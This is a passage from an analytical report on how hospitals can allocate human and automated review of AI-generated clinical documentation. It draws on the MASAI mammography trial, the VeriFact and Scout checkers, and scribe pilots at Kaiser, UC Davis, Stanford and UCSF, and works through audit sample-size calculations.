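| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78.3% |
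| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

Every scope distortion went unreviewed. In a clinic, such an error might turn "no chest pain since yesterday" into "no chest pain", or advice for one week into advice for life. Either could matter a great deal. A hospital that adopted the formula unchanged might fix many wrong numbers but never check for these misleading statements.

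A clinician also has options that the benchmark ignores, such as deleting a doubtful sentence from a message draft or phoning the patient, and neither requires knowing exactly how the software went wrong. Correctability should therefore measure whether the reviewer can correct or stop the output, which would give many hard-to-repair errors a higher correctability value. The impact values also need to change, because the benchmark gives wrong numbers the lowest impact, and a wrong number in a drug dose may be the most dangerous error in a note.

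The size of the formula's reported advantage is uncertain even within the benchmark. When the researchers rewrote the answers to remove telltale wording, the gap in errors remaining after repair fell from 0.165 to 0.077. When they raised both components of correctability by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The formula still did better in most of their other tests with altered values.

Half the answers in the main test were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Park and colleagues also ran the test with 5% of answers wrong, the same rate as in the worked example. Both rankings then put about 84% of the wrong answers in the selected 20%, well above the break-even point. But a score that detects planted errors in short answers may do much worse with real errors in a long clinical note.

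The formula is useful to a hospital for deciding who should do the review. A doctor checking a discharge summary may be unable to correct a claim about the parents' training, while the ward nurse could do it in seconds. Sending the summary to the nurse is better than treating the error as uncorrectable and giving it lower priority, because it raises both the detection rate and the chance of a correction without adding time.

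### Mammography in Sweden

The best test of score-based allocation in practice comes from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden's programme. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

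Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found no sign that cancer detection had fallen. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then published the full detection and workload results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The results for missed cancers required two years of follow-up and appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

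| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, an average of about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07. They found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) without a significant rise in false positives. They made about 181 readings per cancer found, compared with 419 under standard reading.

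An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are the trial's closest measure of how many errors got through. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement as no worse if the trial ruled out an increase of 20%, which it narrowly did.

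The trial did not show that the AI arrangement reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that radiologists in the AI group did far fewer readings and found more cancers at screening, with no evidence that more went undetected.

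The researchers can't attribute this result to the allocation of readings alone, because the software's marks also helped radiologists find cancers. The marks may explain most of the gain in detection, while the single readings explain most of the reduction in workload. A trial would need another group that uses the score but not the marks to separate the two effects.

The score also works less well for interval cancers. *Performance across different versions* tested the software on past scans and found that the version used in the trial gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. Some interval cancers probably weren't visible on the scan, so no score could have found them. Even so, a hospital that judged the newer version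 by the cancers its radiologists already find would see an improvement, although the version was no better at flagging interval cancers.

MASAI supports moving expert time towards higher-risk cases, but clinical notes differ from mammograms in several respects. Radiologists read a screening mammogram mainly to decide whether the woman may have cancer. A note contains dozens of claims, so a single score would have to combine the risks of a wrong dose, an invented symptom and a missing one. It would also have to estimate the risk that the software had made a mistake, rather than the risk of disease, which the MASAI score estimated.

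Every woman in the AI group had a full reading by at least one radiologist, so for most women the trial compared one full reading with two. It doesn't support leaving low-scoring outputs unread, and it didn't test whether a quick look would be enough.

Missed cancers usually become known because patients develop symptoms or a later scan finds them. But if a note leaves out a patient's weight loss, the omission may go unnoticed even after the patient becomes ill, because nobody connects the illness with the note. To learn what its targeted checks miss, a hospital has to closely check some of the outputs that the score did not select.

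### Combining quick and close checks

Under a mixed policy, reviewers check every output briefly and selected outputs closely. With the 1,000 minutes in the worked example, the hospital could spend five minutes on each of the 100 outputs with the highest scores and 30 seconds on each of the other 900, which takes 950 minutes. Reviewers could use the remaining 50 minutes to closely check ten low-scoring outputs chosen at random, to learn what kinds of error the score misses.

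The table compares the policies when the score is good and when it is useless. It assumes that the top 100 outputs contain 40% of the errors if the score is good and 10% if it is useless, and that a 30-second look finds 20% of errors. It leaves out the ten random checks because they would add less than one error to the number found.

| Policy | Errors found with a good score | Errors found with a useless score |
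|---|---|---|
| Quick check of all outputs | 15 | 15 |
| Targeted check of 200 | 24 | 8 |
| Mixed policy | 22 | 13 |

The mixed policy finds two fewer errors than the targeted one when the score is good, but five more when it is useless. It is therefore a sensible choice for a hospital that has a promising score but hasn't yet tested it on its own outputs. The result depends on how many errors reviewers catch in the 30-second look. If they relax because they know an output scored low, and catch 10% of errors instead of 20%, the mixed policy finds 19 errors when the score is good. The hospital could prevent some of that drop by not showing reviewers the score.

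Used alone, a quick look at everything works best when errors are obvious and spread evenly, or when the hospital has no tested score. It suits message drafts where the likely errors are a wrong name or an answer to the wrong question. It works badly when the reviewer has to open another document to see the error, because a minute may be too short to find the right page.

Targeted checks make more sense when errors are hard to see, occur mostly in recognisable kinds of output and do serious harm. The hospital also needs evidence that the outputs it doesn't check carry little risk, and rules that allow it to leave them unread. Guidance like Ontario's doesn't allow clinics to leave visit notes unread, so a clinic that follows it has to choose between quick checks of every note and a mixed policy.

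A clinic can start a mixed policy without any software. It might use a simple rule to select notes for a close look, such as those in which the clinician started a drug or changed a dose, and those from visits with an interpreter. The physician with 20 notes and 30 minutes could spend one minute on each of 16 notes and three and a half on each of the other four. That would be enough time to compare the drugs and doses in those four with the medication list, and to look up a doubtful point or two in the transcript.

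## Having software read every output first

A simple rule for choosing what to read closely, such as picking notes in which a dose changed, finds places where an error would matter but doesn't check whether the dose is right. An automated checker can try to do this by comparing each claim with the record. It saves time only if it passes most correct claims without a flag, and it is safe only if it passes very few wrong ones.

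### From a draft to a list of flags

One of the best-documented checkers for clinical text is VeriFact, from Stanford. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe how it compares a summary of a hospital stay with the patient's chart:

1. A language model rewrites the summary as short claims, each with one subject and one fact about it.
2. For each claim, search software finds the most relevant passages in the patient's notes, up to 50 of them.
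3. The language model compares the claim with those passages and labels it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. Not Supported means that the chart contradicts the claim or bears out only part of it. Not Addressed means that the chart doesn't mention it.
4. A clinician receives the label for each claim with a short explanation, plus a score sheet for the whole summary.

In one example, an AI summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and labelled 27 as Supported. It flagged the claim that he had a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes showed that staff had intubated him for a procedure. Septic shock is a plausible reason, so someone reading only the summary would probably have believed it. VeriFact also flagged a history of heart-muscle disease and an episode of vomiting, because the passages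 it retrieved mentioned neither.

Mistakes can arise at each step. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The software paired them wrongly and produced a claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't show.

The search had the largest effect on the results. When VeriFact used its simplest search and retrieved five passages per claim, its agreement with clinicians on AI-written summaries was 0.50, on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. With 50 passages, agreement was 0.90. If the search misses the right passage, the checker may flag a correct claim.

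VeriFact also treats the chart as true. A mistake that clinicians have since corrected can remain in older notes, and a new patient's chart may contain almost nothing to compare with the summary. Visit notes are harder to check because much of what a patient says during a visit is not yet in the chart. A checker for visit notes would have to search the transcript too, and it would pass any claim that repeats a transcription error.

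### What agreement with clinicians can prove

The final VeriFact study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that VeriFact agreed with clinicians' judgements 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement among clinicians was 88.5%. The test used more than 13,000 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with one summary by a clinician and one by AI for each patient. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, whose records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and are mainly from intensive care.

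Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. When all three chose different labels, other physicians decided.

VeriFact's lead over clinicians largely disappears in a like-for-like comparison. The preprint reported 92.7% agreement, slightly below the final figure, and broke down the results for AI-written summaries:

| How the software divided the summary | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the majority |
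|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

On single claims, VeriFact and the clinicians scored almost the same. The preprint's headline comparison of 92.7% with 88.5% uses VeriFact's score on whole sentences and the clinicians' score on single claims.

The columns also measure different things, because VeriFact's score is its agreement with a vote, while the clinicians' score is their agreement with each other. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, but one clinician in three is outvoted. Clinicians therefore disagree with the majority about half as often as they disagree with each other. Leaving aside the 3.6% of statements on which all three differed, they would match the majority about 94% of the time on single claims and 92% on sentences. Those figures are slightly too high, since each clinician's own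 vote counts towards the majority. By this measure, VeriFact did about as well as a typical clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

High agreement is also easy to achieve when most statements are supported. If 90% of statements are supported, a program that passes everything agrees with the reference 90% of the time and finds no errors. A hospital therefore needs to know how well the checker does on unsupported statements, but the clinicians often disagreed about which statements those were. On the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician labelled Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31–34% of the time, depending on the kind of text.

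Agreement would be 33% if all these statements had split the clinicians two to one. Allowing for the statements on which all three differed, all three must have chosen Not Supported for fewer than one in ten. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because clinicians may have split between Not Supported and Not Addressed, and either label would lead to a flag. But in the AI-written summaries, most of the disagreement was over statements that at least one clinician considered supported.

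The study is therefore good evidence that VeriFact can reproduce the majority judgement of clinicians, especially on statements that the chart clearly supports. It is much weaker evidence about how many errors VeriFact catches, because statements labelled unsupported had often been decided by a two-to-one vote, and three other clinicians might have voted differently. A test with planted errors would avoid this problem.

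Working by hand, the clinicians in the study spent 1,618 hours on nearly 40,000 judgements, or about 2.4 minutes each. They were searching charts of patients they had never met, without links to the relevant passages, so a treating clinician would probably be faster. At 2.4 minutes per claim, checking a summary with 37 claims takes about an hour and a half.

### The Scout trial and the audit of its checker

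Duke's Scout has undergone a randomised trial and an audit of its checker. In the trial, reported by Gao, Balu and colleagues in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed a task for ten patients, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five cases with Scout and five with the record system alone, in random order. The average time was 9.67 minutes without Scout and 6.03 with it, or 37.6% less (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%).

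Participants were told to verify their work when they used Scout, so the six minutes includes some checking, but the researchers don't report how much. Physicians then scored each piece of work from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it.

| Quality of the finished work | Record system alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 |

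The trial ruled out a loss of half a point on any of these scores, which was its goal. Participants still rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of material they haven't gathered themselves. The trial was small, with two to six participants per specialty at a single health system, and Scout's developers ran it. One physician in each specialty both wrote the cases and scored the results.

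Those scores are for work that a person had finished. To examine Scout's own text, the researchers ran a modified version of VeriFact, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, on 70 outputs. The checker compared each group of related statements with the passages that Scout had cited. If it found no support there, it checked the full text of the relevant documents. Stanford uses a similar method for ChatEHR. The checker flagged no errors in 47 of Scout's outputs and 51 errors across the other 23.

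The researchers then checked every claim in five outputs by hand.

| Checker's verdict | Claims | Supported by the chart | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Flagged | 17 | 11 | 6 |

A reviewer who checked only the flagged claims would have read 17 of the 187, or 9%, and found every unsupported claim that the researchers found. Six of the 17, about a third, were unsupported. Two of those six were true but lacked a proper citation, and the other four were false. The false statements included old information that later notes contradicted and symptoms in the wrong category.

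Some of the 11 false flags arose because the judge missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, and others because it treated Scout's rewording as a change of meaning. In one explanation, the judge contradicted itself by listing a patient's chronic gum disease among the conditions it couldn't verify and then confirming that the disease was in the problem list.

Reading 9% of the claims to find all the known errors is an excellent use of time under the allocation rule. But six errors are too few to establish that the checker rarely misses one. Even if it catches all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 54% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Finding no errors in a sample of 170 passed claims is consistent with errors in up to about 2% of all passed claims. The uncertainty is larger than these figures reflect, because claims from the same output tend to be right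 or wrong for related reasons.

The five outputs also seem to have been unusual. They account for 17 of the 51 flags across all 70 outputs, an average of 3.4 each, compared with 0.5 for the other 65. A reviewer checking typical Scout outputs would probably have far less than 9% of the claims to read, but nobody has measured what share of the flags on such outputs would be real or how many errors the checker would miss.

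The checker also doesn't test for omissions, which Gao and colleagues leave for future work. It flagged some missing information in the hand-checked outputs, but that information wasn't relevant to the task. The physicians' completeness scores are reassuring, but they are for the finished work, not Scout's unedited text.

Duke uses the checker to monitor Scout over time, alongside reviews by clinical experts, but participants in the trial didn't see its flags. The VeriFact study also tested the software alone. So neither study shows whether clinicians who see the flags catch more errors than those who don't. Clinicians might examine the flagged claims carefully and then trust the rest too much.

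### What false flags cost

The cost of finding an error with a checker depends on how many flags the reviewer has to examine for each real one:

minutes per real error = minutes per flag ÷ share of flags that are real

Assuming a reviewer can resolve each flag in 30 seconds, finding the six unsupported claims in the Duke audit would take about 1.4 minutes per claim. If each flag takes 2.4 minutes, the average in the VeriFact study, that rises to nearly seven minutes per claim. The 11 false flags alone would take 5.5 minutes at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one.

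The next table gives the time needed to settle the flags in one Scout output. The first row uses the average for all 70 outputs.

| Output | Flags | At 30 seconds per flag | At 2.4 minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 70 | 0.7 | 0.4 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average of the five checked by hand | 3.4 | 1.7 minutes | 8.2 minutes |

Scout saved about 3.6 minutes per task, so resolving the flags would use up the whole saving only in the worst of these four cases. At 30 seconds per flag, the physician with 20 notes and 30 minutes would need seven minutes for the flags if visit notes had as many as the average Scout output. With 3.4 flags per note, the physician would need 34 minutes and would run out of time before reading anything else.

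A lower error rate in the drafts makes false flags a bigger share of all flags. The checker in the Duke audit wrongly flagged 11 of 181 supported claims, or about 6%. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong and the checker catches them all. Among 1,000 claims, it would flag ten wrong ones and about 60 right ones, so only about one flag in seven would mark an actual error. A hospital that switches to a more accurate scribe may therefore find the same checker less useful.

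Software could act on the flags itself so that reviewers don't have to read them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that answers medical questions, splits its answer into single facts and compares each with newly retrieved text. It rewrites any fact it judges false and repeats the process up to three times. But a false flag could then lead the software to damage a correct sentence. If software had rewritten all 17 flagged claims at Duke, it would have altered 11 supported claims to fix six others, two of which needed only a citation. With that many false flags, a person should decide what to change.

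### Other checkers and two reviews

Some checkers score a whole document instead of flagging single claims. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes one by Croxford and colleagues that rates summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores agreed closely with clinicians' (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Such scores could help a hospital choose which summaries to read closely, but a reviewer would still have to find any errors.

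Software that starts from the claims in an output does not check for omissions. To find them, it has to start from the source. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* introduces the tool that drafted the Stanford discharge summaries and presents a method for evaluating such summaries. The method treats omissions and false statements as separate kinds of error.

A checker is more useful for budgeting if it also rates how serious each error is. *MedVAL-Bench* provides a way to test this, using medical texts that physicians have graded by risk across six tasks, including summarising, simplifying and translating. The Duke checker also rated harm, and put none of the 51 errors at moderate or above. But those ratings came from the same kind of model that wrongly flagged 11 claims, so a hospital shouldn't rely on them until clinicians have tested them.

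Two reviews from 2026 looked at the wider use of language models as judges in healthcare. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, examined 134 studies. Those that compared the judge with human experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but the results varied a great deal between tasks. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 studies and found a pattern in that variation:

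| Task | Agreement between the judge and experts |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation | 0.82–0.93 |
| Partly structured assessments | 0.64–0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

The studies used different statistics, so these ranges are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a checker is more reliable on facts in a note than on a suggested diagnosis. The low figures for reasoning partly reflect disagreement among the experts. In one large benchmark, agreement between clinicians was 0.43, compared with 0.47 between the models and clinicians.

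The evidence behind these figures is thin. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 didn't test the judge for bias, and none examined whether its performance changed over time. Only one system had reached routine use. The two reviews probably include many of the same studies, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

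Li, Akhtar and colleagues respond with MedJUDGE, a conceptual framework that sorts uses of these judges into three tiers of clinical risk and sets out what to evaluate under the headings of validity, safety and accountability. Matching the evidence to the risk is sensible, but the review doesn't test whether using the framework leads to safer decisions.

### When the checker and the writer share blind spots

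The main objection to automated checkers is that they may make the same mistakes as the software that wrote the output. Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that models from the same family are trained on the same data and so have the same gaps in knowledge. If one model writes an error into a note, a closely related model may miss it when checking the note. The risk is widespread, because 27 of the 49 studies used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges.

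The argument is strongest when the judge relies on its own medical knowledge, for example to decide whether a diagnosis is reasonable. It is weaker when the judge only has to compare a claim with the relevant passage from the chart. Chung and colleagues used the same Llama model to write the summaries, split them into claims and judge the claims, and it still agreed with the clinicians' majority on 92.7% of sentences. A checker can therefore be useful even when it uses the same model as the writer. But the preprint didn't test a judge from another model family, so it can't show how many more errors a different model would have caught.

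Better evidence may come soon. The final VeriFact study also tested judges from the Gemma and Qwen families, and Chung and colleagues released every judge's labels in August 2026. A Llama model wrote all the AI summaries, so researchers can now compare how many unsupported statements the Llama judges and the other judges pass. The clinicians' disagreements will make the result less clear. A Llama model also split the summaries into single claims, so any blind spots in that step would affect all the judges. CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* lists the use of a single model to write the summaries among the study's acknowledged limitations. A full test would need summaries from several models and judges from each family.

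Only two of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review examined whether a judge favours its own output. Li, Li and colleagues recommend hiding which model wrote the text, repeating the judgement and combining the verdicts of several judges. Combining judges helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose a checker catches 40 of 50 errors, and a hospital adds a second that also catches 80%. The second finds eight of the remaining ten if the two miss errors independently, but none if they miss the same ones. Either way, the hospital has to handle the second checker's extra false flags.

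Changing the model can't fix an error in the source, so someone who was in the room, or who listens to the recording, still has to catch a mistake in the transcript.

### What to measure before relying on a checker

A hospital should first measure how many errors the checker misses, because the claims it passes may get no further review. The hospital can plant errors in realistic outputs and count how many the checker flags, and it can have clinicians examine a sample of the claims that passed. If they find no errors in 300 passed claims, the hospital can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of passed claims are wrong. The sample should come from many randomly chosen outputs, to avoid one as unusual as Duke's five. Two clinicians should label each claim independently, and the hospital should record how often they disagree, because unreliable labels limit how accurately it can measure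 the checker's performance.

A hospital can measure false flags by having clinicians decide whether each flag in a few weeks of ordinary outputs is real, and record how long each decision takes. The share of flags that are real and the minutes per flag are all it needs for the cost formula. Clinicians should judge some flags without seeing the checker's explanation, since a fluent but wrong explanation might persuade them to change a correct claim.

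Omissions need a separate test. Before reading the output, a clinician lists the facts it must include. If the checking software cannot detect omissions, a hospital that relies on it will still have to pay for this work.

The hospital should repeat all these tests for each type of document. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians fell to about 79% on summaries that clinicians had written, even when Not Supported and Not Addressed counted as a single label. The clinicians knew things that weren't in the available notes, so the software had nothing to check many of their statements against. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop if a clinician edits an AI draft before the checker runs, because the clinician may add facts from the bedside that the chart doesn't contain. A hospital can avoid many of those false flags by running the checker before the clinician edits the draft, but then nothing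 checks the clinician's additions.

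## Checking heavily at launch, then auditing samples

Tests before launch measure how well an AI tool works on the outputs tested. After launch, the vendor may update the model, new specialties may start using it and clinicians may read its drafts less carefully. Repeating a full test every month would take more reviewer time than most hospitals have, so they tend to check heavily during a pilot and audit a small sample afterwards. Utah's prescription programme also reduces its checks over time.

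Hospitals have good reason to check more outputs at launch, when they know least about the tool. If reviewers find a recurring error in the second week, the vendor can fix it before thousands of clinicians rely on the software. Later audits of samples show whether the tool still performs as well as it did in the pilot.

### Two scribe pilots

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system with 40 hospitals and about 600 medical offices, tested an AI scribe for ten weeks in early 2024 before introducing it nationally. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* summarises the results, which Kaiser staff published in *NEJM AI*. Greene also works for Kaiser, so this is the organisation's own account.

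More than 1,000 physicians used the scribe in 63,000 patient encounters. They gave star ratings to 14% of the encounters, or about 8,800, and returned 1,252 questionnaires on draft quality, adapted from an established instrument, the PDQI. If each questionnaire covered a different encounter, about 2% of encounters had a structured review. Two members of the quality team read more than 3,600 written comments.

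Physicians gave five stars to 47% of the encounters they rated, four stars to 31%, and one or two stars to 7%. Questionnaire scores averaged 4.35 out of 5 and were lowest for thoroughness. A minority of users said the scribe confused speakers, left out information or made wrong assumptions. Physicians corrected these errors, and Kaiser reported them to the vendor, which improved the software during the pilot.

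Those quick improvements are a strong argument for heavy checking at launch. They also make the averages harder to interpret, because physicians in the first week may have rated a worse product than the one Kaiser later used.

Kaiser clinicians have since used the scribe in more than 4 million encounters. At the pilot's rate, Kaiser would have collected about 80,000 questionnaires, which would have taken physicians more than 6,600 hours at an assumed five minutes each. Kaiser says it regularly monitors its AI tools, but Greene doesn't report how many notes Kaiser now checks.

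A physician might give a high mark to a well-written note with one wrong dose, so a score of 4.35 out of 5 doesn't measure how often notes contain errors. Suki, which sells an AI scribe, argues in a white paper that older instruments such as the PDQI may fail to catch invented doses and omitted diagnoses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*. Suki has a commercial interest in how hospitals judge scribes, but its objection is reasonable.

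For the pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues wrote a short online form on which physicians reported directly whether a draft contained any of four kinds of error. For each kind, the physician rated the risk to the patient if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). The 31 physicians agreed to assess ten drafts on each of two days. Despite reminders, most did fewer, and they assessed 356 of the 620 requested.

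| Kind of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information included by accident or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan, and another wrongly said the patient had diabetes. With 356 drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the serious error rate is about 3.4% to 8.2%. If the sample was representative, about 260 to 620 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had a serious error before the physician edited them.

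The sample may not have been representative. The physicians were volunteers keen to try the software, and those who did fewer assessments may have differed from those who did more. All of them judged notes on their own visits from memory, so they probably missed some omissions.

Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, not including the time spent reading the draft. A hospital that copies the method should budget for both. If reading and comparing each draft took five minutes, 356 assessments would take about 30 hours, plus the time for the form.

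Taylor and colleagues also combined the ratings into a quality score, which shows how an average can hide dangerous errors. Each kind of error can lower a draft's score by up to one point out of four, so a draft whose only fault is a hallucination with the highest risk rating still scores 3. The median score was 4.0 and only 11 drafts scored below 3, although 19 had a serious error. A hospital should report the number of serious errors separately from any overall score.

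### Monitoring after launch at Stanford

Stanford's ChatEHR, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record, produced 23,633 responses in the first 12 weeks after its wide release in September 2025, according to *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 10% of conversations, which contained 2,387 responses, including 719 summaries.

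The team evaluated the summaries with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of clinicians, using a method adapted from VeriFact. They had evaluated summaries from the pilot the same way.

| Result | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries judged | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
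| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

If the sample is typical, ChatEHR wrote about 7,100 summaries in those 12 weeks, containing around 16,600 unsupported claims by the software's count. The real number could be much lower. When researchers at Duke checked a similar system by hand, 11 of its 17 flags were false. If the same share of Stanford's flags were false, its summaries would have about 0.8 unsupported claims each. The software's count also excludes omissions.

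The comparison between the two periods is more reliable than either figure alone, because a judge that flags too much would inflate both. The summaries showed no sign of getting worse when the tool went from about 150 users to more than 1,000. The small improvement could be due to chance or a change in what users asked for.

Clinicians could make the figures more useful by checking a random 50 of the 719 summaries by hand. At an assumed ten minutes per summary, this would take a little over eight hours, compared with 120 hours for all 719. The hospital would learn roughly what share of flags are real and whether the judge misses many errors, and could then adjust the count for the whole sample.

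Stanford monitors its fixed automations differently. These are programs that do the same task each time, such as screening patients for hospice care or looking for infections after surgery. Because the task is known in advance, the team can build a reference dataset of patient records, instructions to the model and answers that clinicians have agreed on. When a supplier updates or retires a language model, the team reruns the automation on the dataset and compares the results with the agreed answers.

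The team also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' records and compares them with the originals. This can reveal a fault in the data supply, such as a missing type of note, that would spoil the output even if the model hadn't changed. Clinicians' verdicts during ordinary work become new entries in the dataset.

Those verdicts can't replace the reference dataset. Clinicians gave feedback on some of the hospice program's suggestions and agreed with 81% of those, but clinicians who review only the suggested patients won't see the suitable ones it missed. The dataset's agreed answers cover both suitable and unsuitable patients, so testing the program against them can reveal missed patients as well as wrong suggestions.

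### What volunteered feedback can show

Many hospitals also let users report problems through a button or a comment box. This costs little and covers every output, but *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that monitoring can't be left to later audits or user complaints alone. Response rates support the point about complaints. Kaiser's physicians rated 14% of encounters during a closely managed pilot, and only about 5% of ChatEHR users at Stanford give feedback.

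Written comments are rarer still. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback from the University of California, San Francisco, where 470 physicians used one company's scribe in 50,123 encounters over about 16 months. Physicians left comments on 467 encounters, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151.

A few enthusiastic reporters can therefore distort the results. When Dai and colleagues used software to group the comments by subject, the second-largest group of safety comments, 67 of 390, concerned sleep medicine. Most of these appear to have come from one sleep specialist. A hospital that ranked problems by the number of complaints might have the vendor work on sleep medicine, even if other specialists had the same difficulties and didn't report them.

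A note that draws no comment may still contain errors. Physicians may fix an error without reporting it, as Dai and colleagues point out, and they can't report errors they miss. At Davis, physicians who were asked to look for errors found at least one that posed some risk in 32% of drafts. If UCSF's drafts had such errors at the same rate, about 16,000 encounters would have had one, compared with the 467 that drew a comment. The two health systems may have used different products, so this is only an illustration, but the gap is too large to treat the comment rate as an error rate.

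Ratings can also be favourable when software finds many faults. ChatEHR users approved of 72.6% of the patient-history summaries they rated, while the automated judge flagged at least two unsupported claims in half of the summaries sampled. Some of those flags were probably wrong or concerned trivial mistakes, but users may also have approved of summaries without noticing the errors. The two figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and a hospital that collected only ratings wouldn't see the discrepancy.

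A rise in complaints is similarly hard to interpret. The software may have become worse, or the hospital may have added users or reminded people where the complaint button is. To tell these apart, the hospital needs an error rate from a sample that it chose itself.

Physician feedback is better than an audit at revealing kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. UCSF physicians reported wrong doses, vague instructions for tapering a drug, and histories attributed to the wrong person. An audit of 50 notes could easily include none of these errors, whereas 470 physicians see every draft they sign. Of the 390 safety comments, 72 were about medicines, which is a good reason to include medicines in an audit but doesn't show how common such errors are.

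Someone still has to read the comments. Software can help group them, but the first attempt at UCSF left 148 of the 467 comments ungrouped, including some that clearly concerned safety. Dai and colleagues had to remove the groups that weren't about safety and run the analysis again. A hospital with a few hundred comments could have someone read them all, as Kaiser did with several thousand.

### How many outputs to audit

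An audit needs to be large enough to have a good chance of including the errors the hospital is worried about. If a share *p* of outputs has a certain error and auditors check *n* outputs at random, then:

chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that a single output is free of the error, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* outputs are. For example, if 1% of signed notes have a serious error, an audit of 50 notes has a 39% chance of including at least one, so auditors who check 50 notes a month would find no serious errors in most months.

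The next table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of meeting at least one error. It assumes ten minutes per check.

| How common the error is | Checks needed | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |

An error that occurs in one note out of 1,000 would affect about 4,000 of Kaiser's 4 million encounters. A full-time reviewer auditing random notes would probably need about three months to find an example. Even if the 356 assessments at Davis had been a random sample and the physicians had noticed everything, there was only a 30% chance of finding such an error. To find rare and dangerous errors, a hospital therefore has to rely more on user reports, automated checkers and audits of high-risk outputs.

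The same formula shows what a hospital can conclude when auditors find no errors. The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result is the one that would give a clean sample 5% of the time:

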